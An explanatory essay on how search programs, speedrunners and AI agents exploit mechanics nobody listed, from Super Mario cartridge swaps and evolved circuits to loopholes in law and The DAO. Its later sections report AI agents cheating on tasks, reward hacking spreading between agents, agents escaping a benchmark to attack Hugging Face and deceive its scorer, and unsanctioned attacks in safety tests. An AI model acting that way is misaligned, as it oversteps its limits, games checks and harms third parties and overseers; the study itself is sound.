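Players were swapping cartridges long before anyone found code execution in *Super Mario Bros.* If a player starts the game, replaces it with *Tennis* while the console is on, takes a few steps on the court and then switches back, the number of steps determines the world in which Mario starts. TASVideos explains that *Super Mario Bros.* stores the starting world in the same memory cell that *Tennis* uses for footsteps. According to *Famicom Super Mario Bros / Tennis cart swap trick*, an archived forum discussion, this works on the Japanese console, but a security chip prevents it on the American one.

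OnehundredthCoin used the same principle to run code. He entered a program through *Super Mario Bros. 3*, which allows code execution almost immediately, and then swapped in *Super Mario Bros.* to run it. According to TASVideos, an early attempt worked only in an emulator, because the emulator imitated open bus incorrectly. In June 2024 the site published a version that ran on a real console and reached the ending in 4:52.65.

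His next idea was to change cartridges while the processor was partway through an instruction. The processor reads or writes one number per cycle and runs about 1.79 million cycles a second. Since two cartridges usually hold different numbers at the same address, a player who could swap them between cycles could choose what the processor reads, without touching the controller.

In *Submission #9626*, OnehundredthCoin used this method to end *Super Mario Bros. 3*. He needed 19 numbers in a row, which change four settings and then make the processor jump to the ending. He wrote a program to search the console's library for 19 consecutive addresses where, for each address, at least one cartridge had the right number. The first solution relied mostly on games he barely recognised, so he gave every game a popularity score and searched again.

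The final list has 16 cartridges. As the console starts, *BurgerTime* supplies half of the address where the program begins, and *Krusty's Fun House* supplies the other half. *BreakThru* then supplies the first instruction, and *Super Mario Bros. 3* supplies the number that goes with it. The sequence takes 30 cycles, or about 17 microseconds. The victory screen's scenery is garbled because the graphics chip ignores many commands just after the console starts.

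| Game | What the player uses | Time to the ending |
|---|---|---|
| *Super Mario Bros.*, cartridge | Controllers, without code execution | 4:57.31 |
| *Super Mario Bros.*, disk | Controllers and the reset button | About 5:15 |
| *Super Mario Bros.*, cartridge | Controllers and one change of cartridge | 4:52.65 |
| *Super Mario Bros. 3* | Controllers | About 0.22 seconds |
| *Super Mario Bros. 3* | Changes of cartridge between cycles | About 0.000017 seconds |

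The 0.22-second time is 13 frames. *Submission #7245* (OnehundredthCoin, 2021) had earlier taken 0.32 seconds. The table's last two rows involve the same *Super Mario Bros. 3* program, but they differ in whether the cartridge slot counts as part of the machine or as something the player may use. A list of the player's possible actions can't be complete until somebody decides which.

Even if the list includes the slot, a player can't swap cartridges fast enough by hand. OnehundredthCoin calculated that they would have 175 nanoseconds to pull one cartridge out and another 175 to insert the next. They would have to move at about 520,000 miles per hour, which would kill them and destroy the console. He spent eight months writing an emulator to simulate the swaps. Decrazyo then built a circuit board that holds five cartridges and switches between them electronically. The board ran a shorter version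 on a real console, starting from a reset and taking nine cycles. The version with 16 cartridges has run only in the emulator.

OnehundredthCoin mentions a joke among players about firing a beam of particles at the console to flip bits in its memory, but he says he prefers to use official hardware. A player with a precise enough beam could change any chosen bit at any chosen moment, like the attacker in Dullien's proof, and would not need a bug in the game.

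TASVideos has no single test for what counts as an input. CoolHandMike, who judged the 17-microsecond run, first considered whether anyone could reproduce it physically. He thought so, since a board that switches 16 cartridges is not much harder to imagine than one that switches five. But the emulator had no sound and couldn't export video, which the site requires for its Standard and Alternative classes, so he accepted the run only for Playground, which has looser requirements.

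He also asked which game the player was playing. With this method, any game for the console could reach its credits in microseconds if the library contained the right numbers, which he thought was far from what people usually mean by speedrunning. He put off the general question until somebody submitted a run of this kind that met the technical requirements. The 2024 run with a single swap had raised a similar problem, but it worked on a console and used a modified version of an emulator that the site already approved.

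### Later finds in 2026

People are still finding such bugs in old games. In October, Kaneko (2026) reported in *『どうぶつの森＋』海外版にて「任意コード実行」バグが発見される* a newly discovered bug that allows code execution in the overseas version of *Animal Crossing*, a 2002 GameCube game. The Japanese headline calls it a "bug letter" that came to light after about 25 years. Programmers could already get their own code into the game by preparing a memory card.

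AI has made it easier to use discoveries like these. IgorOliveira66X, who submitted his rewritten *Super Mario World* in July 2026, started without knowing that the processor would run numbers in memory as instructions if it jumped to them. He used ChatGPT to look up routines in the game's disassembly, find memory addresses and analyse records of what the processor had done. He thinks he could have done this himself, but it would have taken hours or days instead of minutes.

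He relied on ChatGPT much more heavily for one part of the run. It wrote all the code that installs new music while the game is running, a package of almost 49,000 bytes, while he prepared the files and tested the results. He says he doesn't fully understand this part. The new music made the game freeze on the way to the credits, and he couldn't fix it, so he restored the original sound before the end. He got into the game with a method that Masterjun had published years before, so his run is evidence that AI helps a beginner exploit a known flaw, but not that it helps anyone find one.

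In *jailbreaking the switch 2*, Hajhamid (2026) got his own code running on Nintendo's current console, and an AI agent took part in the search for a new way in. But the agent failed at the first goal he set, and the work took about two weeks. He also had to add a Bluetooth gadget to press the power button after crashes.

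## Experiments in which search programs and AI agents used unlisted mechanics

The players who got their own code running in *Super Mario Bros.* knew the console in detail and were trying to break the game. Simple search programs have also found mechanics that a system's makers had not listed, without any information about the system and often against the researchers' wishes. More recently, researchers have tested AI agents that can read a program's code and explain its rules.

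These experiments can show three things. Some measure *ability*, or whether a program can find an unlisted mechanic. Others measure *inclination*, or whether an agent uses such a mechanic when nobody has asked it to, or when someone has told it not to. An agent can have the ability without the inclination. A few experiments bear on *transfer*, or whether results from simulations and computer networks also hold for physical things.

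### Cells connected to nothing

The best evidence on transfer comes from one of the oldest experiments. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a program that designed a circuit by trial and error on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a user can change by loading new settings. The program could use 100 of the cells. The circuit had to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000 by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 for the other.

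Many people thought the task was impossible. An engineer would normally time the input with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell responds within five billionths of a second, whereas one cycle of the lower tone lasts a thousandth of a second.

The program was a *genetic algorithm*, which improves a set of candidates by roughly imitating breeding. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits specifying a complete circuit. The program started with 50 random strings and loaded each into the chip in turn. It then fed the circuit ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order and scored it by how much its average output differed between them. The best candidate passed unchanged into the next generation. To make the other 49, the program usually combined pieces of two existing strings, favouring those with high scores, and flipped two or three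 bits at random.

Thompson ran this for 5,000 generations. At five seconds a test, that comes to about two weeks, during which he worked on another project. At the start, the best circuit gave the same output whatever the input. By about generation 4,100, he could see no errors on his oscilloscope, an instrument that displays a voltage over time.

Some of the intermediate circuits produced voltages that, in Thompson's view, a digital designer would find absurd. The chip's makers meant its transistors to be fully on or fully off, to stand for 1 and 0, and designers follow rules that keep them in those two states. The genetic algorithm had no such rules, so it could also use the voltages in between. In Dullien's terms, digital logic is the chip's intended machine, and the algorithm was searching the behaviour of the real chip.

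Thompson then used another program to find which cells the circuit needed. The program picked cells at random, held their outputs constant, and left them that way if the circuit still worked as well as before. The circuit needed 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet holding one of them constant severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson concluded that they influenced their neighbours by some other route, perhaps through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

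The circuit depended on the conditions it had evolved in. It worked perfectly over the ten-degree temperature range the chip had been through during the experiment, but began to make mistakes when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he loaded the circuit into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another 100 generations, or about seven hours of testing, restored perfect performance.

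Thompson's earlier attempts failed because he scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold, so slightly better circuits scored no higher. He also had to adjust the final scoring formula, since circuits that merely copied the input to the output would otherwise have scored high enough for the search to get stuck on them. No setting could damage the chip, and a reset before each test removed any trace of the previous one, so a bad candidate wasted only five seconds.

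Thompson's result is good evidence that a search program can find unlisted mechanics outside software, because the program found a physical effect that nobody had pointed out to it. The result isn't evidence that the program was inclined to break rules, because a genetic algorithm has no representation of the rules of digital design and so can't disobey them.

### A search for an oscillator that found a radio

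Paul Layzell, who also worked at Sussex, built a circuit board on which a program could connect components through a grid of electronic switches. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which he used the board to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings up and down at a steady rate. Engineers usually set that rate with a capacitor, but Layzell wanted 25,000 swings a second from ten transistors alone.

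In 10 of 20 runs, the genetic algorithm produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Bird and Layzell could not fully explain how these circuits worked. When they replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. They also simulated the circuits, including all the stray capacitance they expected in the real ones, but the simulated circuits didn't oscillate.

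Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. Transistors connected at random hardly ever oscillate, so to get the search going, Layzell had rewarded any strong output, even noise. These circuits earned that reward by amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The waves were stable enough to pass for a good signal during the two thousandths of a second of measurement. Metal tracks on the circuit board, connected to an open switch, served as an aerial. In many of the circuits, the output voltage also rose when someone brought a hand close.

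AI researchers call this *specification gaming*, which means scoring well on a stated goal in a way its author did not want. Layzell's goal rewarded noise, and the circuits exploited that loophole by physical means. Arbital's list of things that a real-world chess player might do includes something similar, making circuits work as a radio to reach the internet. But Layzell's circuits could only receive, and they did nothing with the signal except pass it to a meter.

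The laboratory affected the circuits in other ways too. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as a path to earth. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite equipment meant to smooth the power supply. They worked again only after the program set their switches again in the original order, whether or not the iron was on.

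Bird and Layzell argue that no simulation could have produced the radio. A programmer simulating a circuit has to specify how its surroundings can affect it, and leaves out whatever seems irrelevant. Nobody looking for an oscillator would have included the radio waves from nearby computers. A real circuit is exposed to all such influences, whether or not anyone has listed them. This supports premise 3, that the physical world has mechanics and no rulebook.

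They knew of only one earlier device that had formed a new sense in this way. In 1958, Gordon Pask put electrodes into a dish of iron salt solution, where threads of iron grew along the paths that carried the most current. He rewarded useful behaviour with more current, which let the threads grow further. Without specifying how sound should affect the dish, he trained it in about half a day to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone.

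### Mistakes in simulated worlds

A simulation may have no stray radio waves, but it still has whatever mechanics its programmers put in by mistake. People who breed programs and virtual creatures with genetic algorithms had long swapped stories about such mistakes. Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked for these stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 and published 32 in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). They sorted the stories into four groups, two of which bear on unlisted mechanics. In one, the score didn't measure what the researcher wanted. In the other, the search exposed a bug in the software or hardware.

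The first group includes an attempt to repair a faulty sorting program. The score depended on whether the numbers in the output were in order, so the search produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. The second group includes a student tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved player made moves extremely far from all previous moves. Its opponents' programs expanded their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and lost. The rules allowed a move to any square, and nobody had considered how a distant move would affect the computers.

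Lehman and colleagues got these accounts from the people who ran the experiments, so their evidence is better than the usual rumours. But they call the collection "greatest hits". Like the TASVideos list of games with code execution, it shows that such things happen in many different systems, but not how often.

In *Q\*bert*, an arcade game from 1982, the hero hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours, and a level ends when every cube has the right one. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an *evolution strategy* to train neural networks to play *Q\*bert* and seven other Atari games. Their program made 798 slightly altered copies of a network, had each play, averaged the best 50 to get a new network, and repeated the process. Each training run used 400 processors for ten hours.

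The researchers did three runs for each game and tested each resulting network 30 times. Two of the *Q\*bert* networks averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points, and the third averaged 263,242. It finished the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers didn't know, the game didn't advance to the second level, the cubes began to flash, and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out.

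This worked in only eight of the 30 tests. In the other 22, the same network started from slightly different conditions and got a low score. A speedrunner who finds a glitch works out its cause to repeat it, but this network only behaved in a way that sometimes triggered the bug, without understanding the cause. Another of the evolved *Q\*bert* players used only intended mechanics. It lured an enemy into following it off the pyramid, lost a life but earned enough points for a new one, and then did it again. EZScape, the YouTuber who distinguishes glitches from exploits, would call this an exploit.

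*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek in a space with movable boxes and ramps, each adapting to the other's strategies. They received no reward for using these objects. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls.

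Much later, the seekers discovered "box surfing", in which a seeker used a ramp to climb onto a box, took hold of it and rode it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents propel themselves even when they weren't standing on the floor, which had made no difference until one of them stood on a box. The hiders eventually learned to lock all the boxes before the seekers could move. Up to six strategies emerged, each in response to the one before.

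Hide-and-seek is therefore evidence of ability on both sides. An unlisted mechanic gave the seekers an advantage only until the hiders adapted, and the hiders had many millions of games to do so. The evolved programs in this research also needed huge numbers of attempts, and they could not reason about a mechanic before trying it.

### NetHack with and without rewinding

Programs have won *NetHack*, a text-based dungeon game from 1987, in quite different ways, which makes it useful for comparing methods. The player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon, carry it back up and offer it to a god. Death is permanent. The game generates each dungeon from a starting number, or *seed*, and uses random numbers to determine the results of fights and much else.

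Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) report in *Beating the frontier on NetHack* that software from their company, Antithesis, needs five minutes or less to find a way to win on nearly 80% of seeds. When it succeeds, it usually takes less than two minutes. Antithesis tests other firms' programs by running them inside a simulated computer that always behaves identically given the same inputs, so the software can return to any earlier moment, as with a save state, and try something else. A user, who may be an AI agent, describes part of what to do, and the search fills in the rest.

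The software can win this way without using a bug. If a fight goes badly, it can return to the moment before the fight and act differently until the random numbers turn out well. The finished path may consist entirely of moves that the game's makers intended, with a run of luck that no ordinary player could expect. The unusual ability to rewind comes from the simulated computer, not from *NetHack*. The 80% figure therefore measures how well the software plans and searches when it can easily undo failures, and gives little indication of how often such a search finds glitches.

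An earlier bot, SWAGGINZZZ, did rely on an unlisted mechanic. In 2019 it won *NetHack* on a public server in 7 minutes and 15 seconds by using rented computers to predict the game's random numbers. Under the intended rules, players cannot know those numbers in advance, but the program calculates them, so anyone who can reconstruct the calculation can predict them. According to *SWAGGINZZZ*, its makers' account, a human friend spent the first six minutes looking for a fountain, and the bot then needed only about one more minute. Ryan and colleagues write that the game's developers soon removed the trick.

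An AI agent has also won NetHack by playing it. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won on a public server on 21 September 2026, on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. Kenny believes this was the first win by a language model. In January, he had watched other models struggle and thought they would need carefully handmade software to connect them to the game. GPT-6 Astra wrote that software itself. It could consult the game's source code but couldn't undo moves.

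| Player | Main advantage | Does it depend on an unlisted mechanic? | Could it rewind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAGGINZZZ, 2019 | Predicting random numbers | Yes | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Knowledge and planning | No | No |
| Antithesis, November 2026 | Trying many continuations | Not in the game itself | Yes |

Ryan and colleagues describe the earlier wins by bots and AI models as narrow escapes involving lucky seeds and beginner-friendly characters. Their own system wins far more reliably, but it does so in a copy of the game that it controls completely, whereas a player on a public server gets only one attempt at each dungeon.

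A search program that can rewind a game doesn't always get further than people do. Antithesis named a meeting room after *Tetris* in 2021 because it thought it had beaten the game. Teenage players then learned to reach levels that its software had never reached. In *My quest to see all of Tetris*, Grieser (2026) recounts his attempt to catch up with them. His goal was "rebirth", when the level counter passes 255, the largest number that fits in one byte, and returns to 0. The search got stuck at level 160, and he had to rethink it.

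### Flaws in working software

Few people depend on the programs used in the game experiments. In 2026, AI systems also found serious flaws in software that runs websites, servers and online games. These discoveries are the strongest recent evidence of AI systems' ability, because experienced programmers had written the code and others had been free to inspect it for years.

Glenn Fiedler, who writes networking code that many games use, had been firmly sceptical of generative AI. In July, he had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 review his libraries, and it found security flaws in ten-year-old code. He told Takahashi (2026), in *Network expert Glenn Fiedler warns game programmers to fix game code vulnerabilities*, that he had believed the code was completely secure. He worked through the first night and spent the following days fixing the flaws.

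In the same month, Lee Jia Jie publicly disclosed a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on much of the world's computing equipment. The flaw had been there for two to three years, and on certain configurations it could let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* that Lee was an intern at a security company and had never worked on the kernel before. He used AI to find the bug and show that it caused a crash.

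Lee had prepared his discovery for a hacking competition, but an AI system called KyleBot reported the same bug two days before the event. Two independent searches found the bug, which suggests that the find wasn't a fluke. Lee also said that AI still had blind spots and made reasoning errors, and that people with detailed knowledge of a subsystem could find weaknesses it missed. The kernel's developers have since fixed the flaw.

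*The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) describes how researchers hurried in October to fix a major flaw that AI had discovered in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Details leaked while they were working, and attempts to exploit the flaw surged.

None of these reports counts the programs in which AI looked and found nothing, so they can't provide a success rate. A controlled test described in the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) comes closer. It used a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute, part of the UK government, had security specialists review the design and did not deliberately include a way in, so an agent could get through only by finding a route the designers didn't know about.

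GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 attempts before an unrelated technical problem stopped its last, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The difference between the models shows that the network was not open to just anyone.

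The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse such work, and Thesis9 notes that an error in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. No security staff were watching the network, whereas the hiders in OpenAI's simulation could respond to each new trick. The test shows that a current model can repeatedly find a route the designers missed. It does not show how the model would do against a defended network, or whether it would attack one without being told to.

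### Whether agents cheat

An agent's inclination to cheat is harder to measure than its ability, because researchers have to give it an opportunity to cheat without suggesting that it should. They also have to decide what counts as cheating. The AI Security Institute says a model cheats when it goes beyond the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. This definition covers violations of the intended rules, which the software may well permit.

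The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives results for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios that the company keeps private so that developers can't train models on them. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

The full range is much wider. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates. In one scenario, the user asks for more free space in storage shared by several teams. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The computer allowed the deletion, which required no skill, but a considerate colleague would have left the file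 alone.

These percentages are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences near the top of the ranking therefore mean little, but uncertainty of this size could not explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

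GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in these tests, but it also broke into Zero Energy every time. The institute had told it to break in, while Gray Swan gave it ordinary work. A model may therefore be very good at finding unlisted mechanics but seldom use them unless asked. Gemini 3.8 Flash's results show that a model doesn't need exceptional ability to cheat often when shortcuts are easy to find.

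Unlike a genetic algorithm, a language model can often state the rule it is about to break. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes tests in which models had to solve hacking puzzles within set limits. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The AI Security Institute warned that the consequences may get worse even if the rate of cheating stays the same, because more capable models could find more harmful cheats that are harder to notice.

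The AI Security Institute used another language model to read records of what each agent had thought and done. Since this monitor can miss cases, the institute treats its figures as minimums. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating in its own review of past tests, but may also have missed some. One kind of cheating NIST found was using information the test wasn't supposed to provide, such as an existing fix for the bug the agent was meant to repair.

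Researchers can count cheating more reliably if they add the shortcuts themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts to an established set of computing tasks and automatically detects whether an agent takes one, so no human or AI judge has to interpret what the agent did. Efroni also varies how much the instructions disclose about the shortcut, to see whether a warning about known cheats also discourages unknown ones. Because the researcher supplies the shortcut, the method is better suited to measuring an agent's inclination to cheat than its ability to discover new shortcuts.

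An agent's inclination to cheat also depends on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of earlier submissions. When they were told only that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

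Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection. Among agents that could see a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% still cheated. Agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new task with an empty record (70%, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing). In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheats can spread among agents much as glitches spread among speedrunners after someone posts a video, so a model's low cheating rate when it works alone may be a poor guide to how a large team of its copies will behave.

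### Outside the test

All of these rates come from situations researchers had set up, but agents have also gone outside the limits of a test on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. They were looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scoring program.

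The goal was ordinary specification gaming, but the agents pursued it by attacking a real company. The incident wasn't part of a planned experiment, and it is evidence that the agents were both able and inclined to do this. It also shows that a designer's list of what belongs to a test doesn't limit an agent that can act on things outside it, just as the cartridge slot was part of the game for OnehundredthCoin.

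After this and similar incidents, the UK's AI Security Institute ran tests before GPT-6 Astra's release to see whether the model would do such things. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes scenarios in which the model was supposed only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Other language models simulated everything it interacted with, so it could do no damage. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on the simulated software suppliers, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The institute had switched off the filters meant to block such activity so that it could see what the model would attempt.

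Hugging Face's computers are real, but an agent attacks them as it attacks simulated ones, by sending data to software. The incident is therefore evidence that behaviour seen in a test can carry over to the internet, but it does not show how far the results extend to laboratories, factories or power stations. The Sussex circuits remain the most direct evidence here on that question. They show that an optimiser can use physical effects its designers left out, even when it contains no model of them.

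The experiments also show how many tests a blind search can require. Thompson's program made about 250,000. At five seconds each, they took two weeks, but if each had taken a day, as many experiments in chemistry or biology do, they would have taken nearly 700 years. A more intelligent agent could presumably succeed with far fewer tests. Language models already find bugs by reading code and working out what it will do, whereas an evolution strategy would have to run it repeatedly. But the code they read is a complete description of the program's instructions to the computer. Nobody had such a description of Layzell's laboratory, and the simulated circuits did not oscillate even when the simulation included the expected stray capacitance.

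## Rules among people: locks, contracts and courts

Nobody has a complete description of a hotel or a currency market either, although people have written many rules for both. An agent that acts among people will run into locks, contracts and laws long before it reaches the limits of physics. If premise 3 is wrong and the world does have a rulebook, locks, contracts and laws are the most likely place to find it.

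### Doors, badges and job titles

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, compares real-world barriers to the walls in a video game, which speedrunners get past by changing the numbers in memory that represent them. A hotel room's door, lock and walls are all arrangements of material, and some are easier to move than others. An office guard lets in anyone with the right piece of laminated plastic, whether or not a manager has given them permission to enter.

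Gwern argues that a word like "permission" describes a whole system but none of its parts. Atoms have no colour, so an explanation of colour in terms of atoms must at some level refer only to colourless things. Similarly, an explanation of permission ends in things that contain no permission, such as a badge or a bit in a computer's memory. Anyone who can arrange those things gets the effect of permission without having it. Gwern concludes that backdoors must exist "unless carefully engineered away".

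One of Gwern's examples is a hotel burglary that Geoff Manaugh retells in *A Burglar's Guide to the City* (2016). The thief, Bill Mason, wanted to get into the manager's office, but its door was too closely guarded, so he broke into the suite next to it and cut through the closet wall with a drywall knife. Mason later mocked people who put four heavy locks on an oak door beside a glass window.

Locks have similar weaknesses. In a building with a master key, each lock must open with two keys, the tenant's and the master. The computer scientist Matt Blaze showed in 2003 that such a lock also opens with any key that combines cuts from those two. A tenant can therefore copy their own key, changing one cut, and try other depths for that cut until the lock opens. Repeating this for each cut reveals the master key. If a key has five cuts and each can have ten depths, there are 100,000 possible keys,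 but the tenant needs at most 45 tries, nine for each cut.

The essayist Henrik Karlsson applies Gwern's idea to careers. He says getting a job means finding somebody with a problem and convincing them to accept help with it, although it appears to require qualifications and a job board. A bureaucracy is people and some files, so a caller who finds the person handling the case can often get around the official procedure. Karlsson's main example is Robert Rodriguez, who shot his first feature film for $7,000 without a crew and sold it to Columbia in a deal worth $1.8 million. One reader objected that this isn't much like speedrunning, and that the equivalent of a glitch would be to win an Oscar by hacking the vote instead of making a great film.

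Karlsson's shortcuts work only if someone else agrees to them. Mason didn't need anyone's agreement to cut through the wall, but the hole only got him past the door. The law against burglary still applied, because it isn't limited to entry through doors.

Gwern's argument gives a reason to expect unplanned routes, but it doesn't show how many there are or how hard they are to use. Dullien's array program is also made of bits that mean nothing by themselves, yet he proved that an attacker gains almost nothing by flipping one of them.

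### Loopholes

In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security expert Bruce Schneier defines a hack as something that a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. His fuller definition adds that a hack subverts the system's rules or norms at the expense of some other part of the system. A hacker in this sense follows the rules in a way that defeats their purpose.

Schneier applies the definition to any system of rules. A tax code takes a year's finances as input and gives the tax owed as output, and like software, it has bugs. A 2017 US tax law accidentally raised the tax on benefits for the children of dead service members, leaving some bereaved families with unexpected bills of $10,000 or more. Schneier calls this a bug but not a vulnerability, because nobody can profit from it. An example of a vulnerability is the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", in which a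 company uses the way several countries' laws interact to move its profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to a place with little or no tax. Schneier also finds hacks in finance and sport. The first curved hockey stick, for example, made shots faster and the game more dangerous, but the rules did not mention it because nobody had thought of it.

Programmers can often fix a flaw soon after somebody reports it, but legislators are slower. Congress took about two years to undo the higher tax on those families. Schneier expects AI systems to find loopholes in laws and markets at a speed and scale people have never faced.

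Officials can sometimes close a loophole without a new law. The 2017 act limited how much property tax people could deduct from their income, starting in 2018, and some taxpayers tried to avoid the limit by paying their 2018 property tax early. Just before the end of the year, the tax authority ruled that most of these payments didn't qualify. The authority used interpretation to stop this hack, although Schneier thinks that flexible norms are easier to hack than rigid rules because they leave more open to interpretation.

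### The DAO

The founders of The DAO, an investment fund, tried to do without interpretation. They built the fund on Ethereum, a *blockchain*, which is a record of who owns what that thousands of computers keep in identical copies. Ethereum can also store programs, called *smart contracts*, that hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. The DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization", was one of these programs. In the spring of 2016, investors put in about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth around $150 million, and received tokens that let them vote on what to fund. Some speedrunners treat a game's code as its rulebook, and The DAO's founders took the same view of their fund. They told investors on their website that the code set the fund's terms and that no explanation elsewhere could change them.

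Investors who disagreed with the majority could split off and take their share into a separate fund. The program moved the investor's share to the new fund, paid any reward the investor was due, and then set the investor's balance to zero. But the investor could be a smart contract, which can run its own code whenever it receives a payment. On 17 June 2016, an attacker used a contract that responded to the reward by requesting the split again. The balance was not yet zero, so the program moved the same share a second time and made another payment, which triggered another request. With a share of 100 ether, 30 requests would move 3,000. When the attack stopped, about 3.6 million ether, worth around $50 million, had gone into a fund that the attacker controlled.

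In an open letter signed "The Attacker", a writer whose identity was never confirmed defended taking the ether as a legitimate use of the code's terms and threatened legal action against anyone who took it away.

The code also gave the investors time, because a new fund couldn't pay anything out for about four weeks and so the attacker could not yet spend the ether. Volunteers used the same flaw to move most of what remained in The DAO out of reach. Programmers proposed a change to Ethereum's software that would freeze the stolen ether, but dropped it when others found that attackers could use it to clog the network. They then wrote a version that moved the ether from The DAO and its offshoots, including the attacker's fund, into a contract that let investors withdraw their money. In an online poll weighted by holdings, 87% of the vote was in favor, though the voters held only about 5% of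 all ether. On 20 July, most of the network switched to the new version.

Under the old software, the investors had no sure way of getting their ether back. After the attack, Ethereum's users changed how the software treated one group of accounts. A minority objected on principle and kept running the old version under the name Ethereum Classic. The attacker still had 3.6 million coins on that ledger, but each was worth only a small fraction of an ether on the new one.

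In Dullien's terms, the code was the intended machine, according to the website, so by definition nothing the code did could be a malfunction. After the money was gone, it became clear that most investors had intended a different machine, in which they could withdraw each share from the fund only once.

### Three cases in court

Ethereum's users could settle the matter among themselves, but courts have to apply existing law. They have responded differently to the argument that the code permitted what someone did.

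In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the trading firm B2C2 wanted to keep what an exchange's software had given it. Quoine ran the exchange and also placed most of the standing offers on it. B2C2 used a program that based its prices on other people's offers. In case there were too few offers, B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate.

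On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its own offers. The program stopped, and over the next six days the remaining offers ran low. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It bought ether for them at the best price available, which was eventually B2C2's. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for 3,093 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades.

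B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was irreversible, and the court found no other term that let Quoine cancel the trades on its own. Quoine also argued that the two customers had bought by mistake. The majority held that they had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) notes that four of the five judges formed the majority. The fifth, Jonathan Mance, thought that any reasonable trader who saw such prices would have known something was badly wrong.

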